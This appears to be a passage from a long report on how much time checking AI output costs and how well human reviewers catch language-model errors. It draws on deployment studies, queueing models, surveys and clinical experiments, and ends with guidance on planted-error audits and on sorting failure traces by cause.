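A deployment in Portugal used a simpler signal than confidence. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme that reimburses citizens for energy-saving home improvements. It received about 80,000 applications with eleven documents each, and reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items for every application. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, read the documents. If what it found for an item, such as the invoice value, matched the applicant's form, the software marked that item as needing no verification. Otherwise, it flagged the item for a manual check.

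The researchers examined about 7,000 verification fields from 200 test applications and judged in hindsight that 76% needed no human intervention, because the system's output was either correct or wrong in an obvious way, such as a misplaced digit. A reviewer doesn't know beforehand which fields those are. The dangerous fields are those that the system passes despite a real discrepancy, and the researchers found few of them.

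Reviewers' productivity rose by only 20.1%, partly because cutting the number of fields to check doesn't cut working time by the same proportion. If checking these fields had taken 22% of a reviewer's day, removing 76% of that work would raise productivity by about 20%. Some reviewers also lost confidence in the tool after seeing errors, even though these were mostly minor or false alarms, and reviewers who recheck the fields marked as safe save no time.

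Faster work did not visibly lower the quality of decisions. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4% after the tool was introduced. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so differences in the later applications or the reviewers' growing experience may explain some of the fall.

In another Portuguese programme, the same team used GPT-4o to summarise companies' funding applications. Summaries that reviewers wrote without the tool scored 0.77 for similarity to the model's, where 1 means the same, and those written with it scored 0.99. Marques and colleagues regard this as better alignment, but it could equally mean that reviewers accepted the model's text almost unchanged.

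### How faster work can lengthen the queue

So far the cost of a check has been the reviewer's own time. In a busy office, it also includes the time of everyone waiting behind the task. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that handles randomly arriving tasks one at a time. The average wait before the team starts on a task is

W = λq / 2C(C − λm)

- λ is the number of tasks that arrive per hour.
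- C is the team's capacity, in hours of human attention per hour of clock time.
- m is the average attention a task needs, in hours, including any later rework.
- q is the second moment of that time, meaning the average of its square.

The square appears because more tasks arrive while the team works on a six-hour case than on a one-hour case, and each of those tasks also waits longer.

Suppose that 0.8 tasks arrive per hour and the team's capacity is 1. Done by hand, a task takes an hour on average, with a second moment of 1.25. The wait is

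(0.8 × 1.25) / (2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 2.5 hours

Now a model drafts everything. Each draft needs 0.3 hours of review, and 8% of drafts contain an error that escapes and causes 6 hours of rework. So 92% of tasks take 0.3 hours and 8% take 6.3. The average falls to 0.78 hours, but the second moment rises to about 3.26. The wait becomes

(0.8 × 3.26) / (2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.78)) ≈ 3.5 hours

The team's average handling time per task falls by 22%, but people wait an hour longer. A manager who looked only at handling time would miss the longer wait.

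More careful review can shorten this queue. If reviewers spent 0.5 hours on each draft and this halved the share that needs rework, the wait would fall to about 1.9 hours. Preventing a few very long cases would shorten the wait by more than the extra 12 minutes per draft would lengthen it.

Whether the model shortens the wait also depends on how fast tasks arrive. In this example, it starts to do so at about 0.88 tasks per hour. At 0.95, the wait is almost 12 hours by hand and about 6 with the model, because the lower average time per task keeps the team further from its limit. Above one task per hour, the manual queue keeps growing, while a team using the model can keep up with almost 1.3. The model is therefore most useful to an overloaded team, provided that review and rework together take less time than doing the task by hand.

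An overloaded team also has a reason to check less. Bartolucci and Vivo find that reviewers should examine a draft only when its risk of error, multiplied by the loss from an escaped error and the rate at which review removes errors, exceeds the value of the reviewer's time. This is the same trade-off as in the basic rule, except that the value of reviewer time rises with the queue. Suppose every minute of checking Lijo's briefs also imposes a minute's worth of delay on other clients. A full check then counts as 54 minutes instead of 27. If the loss from an escaped error is still 600 minutes, the threshold for checking rises from 4.5% to 9%, and drafts with a 6% risk now go out unread even though the reviewers show no laziness or automation bias.

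This can happen just when the drafts get worse, because the end of a quarter may bring both more work and harder work. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a riskier mix of drafts made the queue more congested and raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%. Their model leaves out much of real office work, such as senior staff who handle only difficult cases, and they have not yet fitted it to workplace data. But it suggests that an employer who wants careful checking has to provide spare capacity for it.

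### When the reviewer doesn't bear the loss

The basic rule also sets different thresholds for different people. If the employer loses 600 minutes to an error that an employee missed, but the employee loses only 100, a full check is worthwhile for the employer at error rates above 4.5% and for the employee only above 27%.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) examines this conflict mathematically. A worker can do a task by hand, or give it to an AI system and either accept the result or check it. Workers choose whatever suits them best, given the effort and their own stake in success. A small difference in ability can make one worker check carefully while another, almost as good, checks nothing. The employer may see both produce work faster and not notice the difference in checking until something goes wrong.

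In this model, better AI can make some workers' output worse. A worker who is good at the task but poor at spotting errors might have done it by hand when the system was weak. Once the system improves enough to be tempting, the worker delegates to it, even if it is still less reliable than they are. Huang and colleagues illustrate their measurements with 38 cases from a larger dataset, all diagnosed by one clinician. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases, and the AI system did so in 36.8%. With the system's help, the clinician took 117 seconds instead of 173, but the match rate fell to 39.5%. Results from one clinician don't establish a general pattern, and the researchers present them only as an illustration.

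In the model, rewarding visible checking leads to more of it. Choosing what to reward is hard in an office, because software can record that someone opened a source document but not whether they read it.

### What workers say about the time

Several companies have commissioned surveys on how long people spend checking AI output. All of these companies sell software or AI products, and some sell a remedy for the problem their survey describes.

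The largest figure comes from a survey of 2,275 senior finance decision-makers that the research firm IDC ran in February 2026. Its sponsor, Sage, is an accounting software company that advertises AI whose outputs are easy to trace. According to *Finance Leaders Demand AI Transparency as 71% Reject Unexplained Decisions* (2026), finance professionals spend nearly 13 hours a week reconstructing, validating and defending AI outputs. In the United States, 19% reported 30 hours or more. Thirty hours is most of a working week, so some respondents may have counted work they would have done without AI, such as ordinary financial review.

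Quinn's *AI Burnout Costing UK Firms £29 Billion A Year* reports a much smaller figure, 2 hours 30 minutes a week per worker spent checking or redoing AI output, compared with 2 hours 41 minutes using AI. The figures come from a Censuswide survey of 1,000 British decision-makers, commissioned by UnlikelyAI, an AI company whose founder argues that language models are the wrong choice for some tasks. They are employers' guesses about their staff's time. They also compare checking with time spent using AI, not with time saved, so they can't show whether checking cancels the gain. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* explains that the £29 billion is the wage cost of the checking hours across large British firms. The full amount would be a loss only if the AI had saved nothing.

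*Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity*, from the document software company Foxit, presents a Sapio Research survey of 1,000 office workers and 400 executives in Britain and the United States that asked about time saved as well as time spent checking. Executives estimated that AI saved them 4.6 hours a week and that they spent 4 hours 20 minutes validating its output, a net gain of 16 minutes. Office workers reported saving 3.6 hours and spending 3 hours 50 minutes, a net loss of 14 minutes. But respondents may already have deducted checking time when they estimated the time saved, in which case subtracting it again would count it twice.

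For *Beyond Productivity*, a report by the business software company Workday, Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 people at large organisations in November 2025, all of whom used AI at work or had direct exposure to it. Time spent fixing poor AI output came to 37% of the time saved, so by this measure most of the time saved remained. But the time lost covers only AI output that respondents received from other people, and leaves out the time they spent checking their own. The 37% is also less exact than it looks, because it was calculated from the midpoints of broad ranges.

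These surveys show that many people feel checking takes up a noticeable part of their week. They are a poor guide to the net effect, because people misjudge how much time they save. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers on 246 tasks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) recounts that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. That error is larger than most of the net gains and losses in the surveys.

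Saving time does not necessarily lead to more output either. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) asked workers how AI had changed their working time and the amount they produced, and found a correlation of 0.008 between the two, which is practically zero. Both answers were again self-reported. Some workers may have used the saved time to improve their work or take a break, neither of which would increase the amount they produced.

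### What controlled studies measured

METR's trial is the best-known evidence that AI can slow skilled people down, but it is weaker evidence than its headline result suggests. Lijo reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of 19% when comparing typical tasks and 24% when comparing total hours. Because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* attributes the slowdown to tasks that were unfamiliar to the model, which made explaining and checking the work take longer than doing it. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

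The trial also used tools from early 2025. In a follow-up later that year, nine returning developers took about 18% less time with AI. By then, METR had lost confidence in the experiment because developers increasingly refused to work without AI and the tasks they submitted were probably not typical. The two results suggest that the slowdown did not last, but they don't indicate how much time AI now saves.

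Speed can also hide a loss of quality. The experiment with consultants and GPT-4 mentioned earlier deliberately included a task that the model did not do well. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo divides the time saved by the increase in errors and finds that the consultants saved about 47 minutes for each additional wrong answer. If a wrong answer would lose the client more than that time is worth, the consultants should have done the work themselves. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the same calculation works for any model if someone measures both time and errors.

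Some people work more slowly with a language model but produce better work. In a trial that Lijo cites, physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case and scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning. Anyone who measured only hours saved would count this result as a failure.

The effect can differ between people doing the same job with the same tool. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomised experiment, found that product managers accounted for most of the time saved. Professional designers reported no statistically significant saving, possibly because they see more to correct in a draft that a manager would accept as usable.

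### When checking cancels the gain

The main question is how long a check takes compared with doing the work. In OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from real professional tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt. At those rates, if an expert reviews every output, the work can be at most 3.7 times as fast, even with a perfect model that answers instantly.

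Failed drafts reduce the gain further. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes per draft. If the expert must redo every failed draft from scratch, checking cancels the gain when about 72% of the drafts fail. Lijo puts the speed-up at 1.12 times under the pessimistic assumption that 61% failed, and at 3.56 times if failed drafts take no time to fix. Newer models should fail less often and bring the speed-up closer to 3.56 times, but only faster or less frequent review can raise that limit.

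When a tool extracts fixed fields from a document, a reviewer can compare each field with its source in seconds, so the tool may be worth using even if someone checks every field. Ahuja expects that a tool whose every output is checked would not be worth using for work that depends heavily on judgment, where checking an answer takes nearly as long as reaching one. A lawyer who must read the whole contract to find out what a summary left out saves only the time it would have taken to write the summary.

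Between these cases, the gain depends on how much the reviewer can safely skip. If doing a task by hand takes an hour and checking the model's version takes 50 minutes, checking everything saves at most 10 minutes per task. Skipping half of the checks raises that to an average of 35 minutes, not counting the errors that escape. If skipping lets through one extra error per hundred tasks, it still saves time overall as long as that error takes less than 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours, to deal with.

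Bartolucci and Vivo point out that AI looks cheaper than it is when customers, auditors or other departments do the rework, because nobody counts their hours. Colleagues do some of this rework too. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* cites a 2025 survey by the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab, in which 40% of 1,150 US employees said that in the previous month they had received AI-generated work that looked good but lacked substance. The sender of such work may truthfully say that AI saved an hour, even if the recipient spends two hours finding out what is wrong with it.

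## How well people catch a model's errors

Whether a check is worth doing depends on how many errors the reviewer finds. In two recent experiments, doctors caught about a third of a language model's errors.

### How automation bias works

Automation bias grows out of the sensible habit of trusting a source that has been reliable. Someone who has read fifty good drafts expects the next one to be good too, so they skim it. They also see the draft's answer before they have worked out their own. Rejecting it takes more work than accepting it, because they have to notice a problem, find the right answer and be prepared to overrule the system.

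Researchers distinguish two mistakes people make when they rely on a system. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice. For example, a manager plans around a sixty-day notice period because the model's summary incorrectly gave that figure. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no warning. The same manager might let a contract renew because the summary left out the renewal clause.

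Some conditions make people more likely to miss a model's errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research showing that people skip independent verification most when they are under mental strain. It adds that the fluent explanations language models give with their advice make that advice more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent text worsens automation bias but found no study that had tested this directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often than others do.

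A reliable system can make its errors harder to catch. If one draft in 500 contains an error, a reviewer who reads twenty a day sees one about every five weeks, and if they miss it they may never find out. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) hypothesize that people increasingly rely on a system more than they have reason to, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this. They provide no measurements.

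Better models can help less than their error rates suggest, because reviewers may relax as errors become rarer. Suppose a model makes ten errors in every hundred drafts and an alert reviewer catches eight. A better model makes only three, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches one, so two errors still get through. How quickly real reviewers relax is uncertain, because experimenters usually plant far more errors than a working product would make. With realistic error rates, they would need a very large number of drafts to see enough misses.

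### Earlier experiments with decision aids

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it among doctors who used software for advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* highlights an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

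| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even when the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave a wrong rating about a fifth of the time, so they were not simply copying it. But a wrong suggestion misled even very experienced radiologists more than half the time. These figures don't carry over directly to practice, because the product did not exist and few hospitals would keep one that was wrong 30% of the time.

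Explanations have a poor record of helping people catch bad recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of second opinions, recounts a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice helped greatly, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy well below what people achieved unaided.

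### Doctors reviewing a language model's answers

In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested the kind of review that many clinics now rely on. They asked 20 primary-care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a significant error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One draft got a medicine's name wrong, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

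In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average doctor missed two thirds of the faulty AI-generated drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor caught all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have overestimated how well these doctors checked the drafts.

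The simulation did not measure how many mistakes the doctors would have made in replies they wrote themselves, and no real patient depended on the answers. The researchers suggest that the doctors grew less vigilant because most drafts were fine. That is plausible but untested, because all the doctors reviewed drafts with the same error rate.

People trained in AI can still be misled by a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six invented cases and could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o if they wished. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted serious errors into the other group's. The group given errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic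 reasoning. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training reduced the effect of the errors.

People miss errors because they defer to the system or because they don't know the right answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides data that help to separate these causes. The 46 participants, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 questions alone. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer with cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

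The published counts imply that the tool was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors still finished with the right answer in 31 of these, about the same catch rate as in the message simulation. They finished with a wrong answer in the other 61. In 44 of those, the doctor had already been wrong before seeing the tool's answer, and in 17 the doctor had been right but deferred to the tool. Most of the missed errors therefore came from gaps in the doctors' knowledge, although some of these doctors might have found the right answer if they had not stopped looking once they saw the tool's.

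The doctors removed 31 of the tool's errors, but they also finished with a wrong answer in 67 decisions where the tool was right. If they had accepted all of the tool's answers, they would have scored 87.5%. This shows that a reviewer who is less accurate than the model can lower the average quality of the output while catching some of its worst errors. It doesn't mean that a clinic should drop review, since exam-style questions leave out much of what a doctor learns from a patient.

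*AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial from 2026 in which doctors who used a model made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources. However, the doctors who used the model did not clearly do better than the model alone.

### Programmers and annotators

A model's comments can draw a reviewer's attention to the wrong place. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which expert developers checked code using reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

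Telling people that a model wrote a piece of code does not seem to make them check it more carefully. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with 32 participants, people spent longer on code labeled as model-written but did not examine it more closely.

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a much larger experiment and registered their hypotheses beforehand. They hired 410 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy or housing affordability. Some workers had no help. Others saw a model's suggested labels as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form.

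The suggestions did not make workers faster. On the New York excerpts, workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without help and between 66 and 79 seconds with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4. Some of the extra time may have gone into answering a question about how good the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions also felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others, so inattention is unlikely to explain the shift.

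Reasonable people disagree about which themes an excerpt contains, so nobody can call these labels wrong. But when Schroeder and colleagues evaluated the model against them, its measured performance rose significantly, because the labels had shifted toward the model's own. A company could likewise overestimate a model's accuracy if it bases the estimate on how often reviewers change the output.

### Evidence that people resist wrong output

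Other studies have found little automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked with and without a model that analyses tissue images. Using the model made them less accurate in only 32 observations (0.6%). In 12 of these, they adopted the model's incorrect suggestion.

That figure is hard to compare with the others because it is a share of all observations, including those where the model was right and could not have misled anyone. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors abandoned a right answer for the tool's wrong one in 17 cases, which is only 2.3% of all decisions but 35% of the cases where they had been right and the tool was wrong. A hospital needs the share of all decisions to know the total harm, and the share of errors caught to know whether its reviewers can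 stop an error.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, so the doctors evidently weren't copying wholesale. The comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

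Some reviewers catch most errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech recognition. But a misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, whereas a language model's error usually reads as smoothly as the text around it. The same paper warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

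*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined 37 user studies. Some found that people trusted the system over their own judgment, and others found little or no sign of this. The results conflicted even among domain experts who had the same role of accepting or rejecting a system's recommendation. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the disagreement comes from poorly described tasks, tasks without a realistic context, and too few tests with the people who would use the system.

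A crowdworker in an experiment who labels conversations about a city they may never have visited has little independent basis for rejecting a suggestion, and loses nothing if it is wrong. Their behaviour is good evidence about other work with those features, such as cheap data labelling, but weak evidence about a lawyer who knows the client and could lose a licence. The doctors also missed many errors, so expertise doesn't guarantee reliable checking. Most of those doctors worked on invented cases, so their catch rates also need confirmation from real work.

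### Oversight that exists only on paper

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies. They assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes and overrule them, but Green finds that the evidence mostly contradicts this. Green argues that requiring oversight can do harm when the overseers can't do the job. The policies leave the algorithm's flaws in place and make it easier to adopt, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the human reviewer. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that reviewer.

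Suppose a benefits office would refuse to use a system that gets 6% of decisions wrong. The vendor promises that staff will review every decision, and the office assumes this will cut the error rate to 1%. If the staff catch only a third of the errors, 4% of decisions will still be wrong. The office has then adopted a system it might have rejected had it known how few errors the staff would catch.

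Green's argument is strongest when an office would not have bought the system without the promise of human review. If the office would have bought it anyway, staff who catch a third of the errors are better than no reviewers, provided they don't add many errors of their own. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both before the agency goes ahead. In 2025 Green also said that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi, *Green*, 2025).

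Much of the writing on language models repeats the assumption that Green criticised. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for these models and found that the literature often calls for human oversight without stating who should review the output, what evidence they should see or whether they may overrule it.

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer has a place in the procedure but lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgment. The review becomes a formality that people complete because the workflow requires it. You can't tell from an approval rate whether this has happened, because a reviewer who approves 98% of drafts unchanged may be receiving excellent drafts or may not be reading them.

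In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who used generative AI for documentation reported checking 70% of its output on average, although most had seen it make clinically relevant errors. Those who trusted the tools more checked less. They may have become complacent, or learned which passages need attention and skimmed the rest.

### Designs that help reviewers

Kasneci and Kasneci accept much of this criticism but think organisations can make oversight real if they design it properly and test whether it works. Experiments support some designs better than others.

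Highlighting possible errors is one of the more promising ways to help people catch them. Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture ran a field experiment with 140 of the firm's research professionals, who wrote executive summaries from ChatGPT output. According to Fortune (2024), the output had varying amounts of highlighting to mark correct passages, potential errors and omissions. MIT Sloan explains that the highlighting was meant to add enough friction to make people stop and think. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* concludes that such highlighting can direct attention to content that needs a closer look without sacrificing efficiency.

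But the highlighting tool in the experiment was hypothetical. A working tool has to find the suspect passages itself, and readers may pay less attention to unmarked text. The developers whose attention shifted to minor problems illustrate this risk. Before relying on highlights, a deployer should measure how many errors people catch outside them. Highlights could also show how confident the model is. In March 2026, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* was recruiting 50 physicians to test colour-coded confidence signals.

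Another design asks reviewers to record their own answer before they see the model's, which should stop the model's answer from becoming their starting point. In the 2026 trial in *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with the model than with conventional resources whether it gave the first opinion or the second, so the benefit didn't depend on the doctor deciding first. Deciding first also doesn't prevent people from deferring to the model. All of Chanda and colleagues' doctors had committed to an answer, and some still abandoned a correct one.

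Reviewers who reach their own answer before seeing the model's save no time, because they do the whole task themselves. The method suits quick decisions, such as classifying a document, or a small sample of longer ones. It also lets an organisation compare reviewers' first and final answers to see how often they change their minds and whether they were right to.

Easier access to evidence should help people catch errors, because they defer more when an output is hard to verify. In the dermatology experiment, the tool was right 92.9% of the time when a majority of doctors judged that at least one citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

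But citations also made wrong answers more persuasive. The table shows how often doctors did the right thing when they disagreed with the tool and either they or the tool was right.

| What the doctor should have done | A citation seemed to support the tool | No citation seemed to support the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the tool's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Keep their own correct answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

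The figures for keeping a correct answer rest on only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not assign supportive citations at random, so wrong answers that came with them may have been more plausible to begin with. In the disagreements where a citation seemed to support the tool, the tool was right 121 times and the doctor 23 times. A doctor who wanted the best average score should have deferred to the tool in all of them, but a hospital that employs reviewers to catch the tool's errors needs them to recognise the 23 cases where the doctor was right.

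Reviewers therefore need evidence that could prove the model wrong as well as evidence that supports it. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend showing the exact passages behind a claim, separating evidence from inference and displaying sources that conflict. For a contract summary, this could mean showing the notice clause next to the model's statement and listing the clauses the summary didn't use. A reviewer might find the missing renewal clause from that list, but not from citations for the other statements.

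A checklist of known failure modes can prompt people to look for errors. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) sorted errors in 68 answers to scientific questions into 20 patterns. When ten other scientists used the scheme, it helped them detect problems they had overlooked. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how many more errors a reviewer would catch at work.

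### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can test its reviewers by slipping outputs with known errors into the normal queue and counting how many they catch. Kasneci and Kasneci propose this detection rate as one sign of whether oversight is real, along with review time and how often reviewers override the system or escalate a case. If a reviewer approves 98% of drafts and catches nearly all the planted errors, the drafts are probably good, but the same approval rate is little evidence that the drafts are good if the reviewer catches almost none.

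The catch rate for planted errors also gives an estimate of how many real errors reviewers missed. Suppose they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and find 30 real ones in the same month. There were then probably about 50 real errors (30/0.6), of which they missed about 20. With only 20 planted errors, however, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which means they could have missed between 7 and 53. A company would usually have to combine results across reviewers or months before it could rely on the estimate.

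The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Obvious typing mistakes would make reviewers look better than they are, so the planted set should include the kinds of error the model actually makes, especially omissions. It should also include outputs known to be correct. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything, and the organisation would miss the harm done when reviewers overrule correct answers, as the dermatologists did.

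Someone must remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before the output reaches a customer or patient. If managers use the results to punish people, reviewers may spend their effort guessing which drafts are tests. Experiments have used planted errors mainly to measure people, so it is less certain that regular planting would keep reviewers alert, though they would at least encounter errors more often.

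### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs to know the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and the improvement was much smaller when the model's output was biased. The people a model helps most may be the least able to check it. Before assigning someone to review a model, an employer can give them some of the same tasks to do unaided. If they make more mistakes than the model, their corrections will need checking too.

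Reviewers also need time. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need an hour and a half for editing. A clinic that schedules only half an hour is in effect choosing to leave much of the text unread. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, which would also protect reviewers when a queue builds up.

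People checking a model's output need easy access to the original evidence. A doctor checking a drafted reply, for example, should have the patient's message and record on the same screen.

Reviewers need the authority to reject a model's actions, both in their job description and in the software. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, where the agent can still proceed after a rejection is recorded, from an effective gate, where the rejection changes what the agent can do next. An organisation can test which one it has by rejecting a harmless action and checking whether it still goes through. Reviewers also need protection from pressure to approve, because an employee whose manager complains about every delay will soon stop rejecting actions.

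Reviewers learn little without feedback on the errors they missed, which usually come to light months later in another department, if at all. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who had previously encountered errors checked more of the output. The survey can't establish that the experience caused the extra checking, but it gives organisations a reason to tell the person who approved an output about each error they missed. If the organisation planted the error itself, it can do this the same day.

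## Reading records of failures and sorting them by cause

Error analysis is a way to find the mistakes that recur. People read traces, note what went wrong, sort the notes into failure modes and count how often each occurs. The organisation can then fix the system that produces the mistakes. If it only corrects bad outputs one at a time, it may go on correcting the same mistake for months.

Much of the current advice on this comes from Hamel Husain, a machine learning engineer, and Shreya Shankar, a computer scientist. They have a commercial interest in the method, because they teach it in a paid course that, according to Husain, has had over 5,000 students from more than 500 companies. They did not invent it, though. In Lenny's Podcast's *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders* (2025), Shankar traces its terms to social science, and Husain shows an eight-year-old lecture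 on error analysis by Andrew Ng, a well-known machine learning researcher. ("Evals" is short for evaluations, meaning tests of whether an AI system does what its builders want.)

### From traces to failure modes

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, recommend starting by having one person who knows the subject review about 100 randomly chosen user interactions. For a tool that analyses legal documents, that person would be a lawyer. A team with no users yet can have a model invent requests and then run them through the system, but the resulting records can't show how common a failure will be in real use.

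The expert reads each trace, decides whether it passes or fails, and writes a free-form note on what went wrong. This step is called open coding. Social scientists use "coding" to mean attaching labels to text, and the coding is "open" because the reader starts without a list of labels. The note should describe the problem in enough detail for a new employee to understand, and leave the cause for later. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, the pair's long guide, also advises recording problems that aren't the model's fault. For example, if a support agent says an order has shipped but has no way to fetch the tracking link, the expert still records the missing link because the customer didn't get it.

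Beginners should note only the first failure in each trace, because one early mistake can cause several later ones. Vo (2025), in *Hamel Husain's Guide to AI Quality with Error Analysis and Claude Workflows*, gives the example of an apartment-leasing assistant that received the text "What's up to four month rent?" The assistant took this as a question about special offers when it should have asked what the person meant, and the misunderstanding shaped the rest of the conversation. A reviewer who noted every odd reply after that would count one problem several times, and the team might try to fix replies that would have been fine if the assistant had understood the question. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), a study of agents that look for security flaws in software, similarly merged related evidence so that an error and its consequences did not count separately.

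Noting only the first failure also undercounts failures that tend to come late. Suppose an assistant misreads the request in 40% of conversations and, independently, books the wrong time in 20%. If the misreading always comes first, the reviewer will record wrong times in only 12% of conversations (20% of the remaining 60%). Once the team fixes the misreading, the recorded rate of wrong times will rise from 12% to 20%, although the actual rate hasn't changed. Reviewers with time can avoid this by noting every failure that wasn't caused by an earlier one, which Husain and Shankar also allow in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (2025).

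Next, the expert groups similar notes into failure modes, which is called axial coding, and counts the notes in each group. Husain and Shankar suggest fewer than ten groups. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that there is no single correct grouping, because the categories depend on how finely the person sorting divides them. A category is useful if the team can see from it what to work on. "App crashes after login" and "login takes too long" could both go under "login issues", but one is about stability and the other about speed, so a team that merged them would have to separate them again before fixing either.

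Reviewers can stop reading when new traces no longer reveal new failure modes or change the existing ones, a point qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation. Shankar says on Lenny's Podcast that some people need 60 traces and others only 15. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of agents that repair code, set a stricter rule and stopped only after two consecutive batches of 50 traces produced no new labels.

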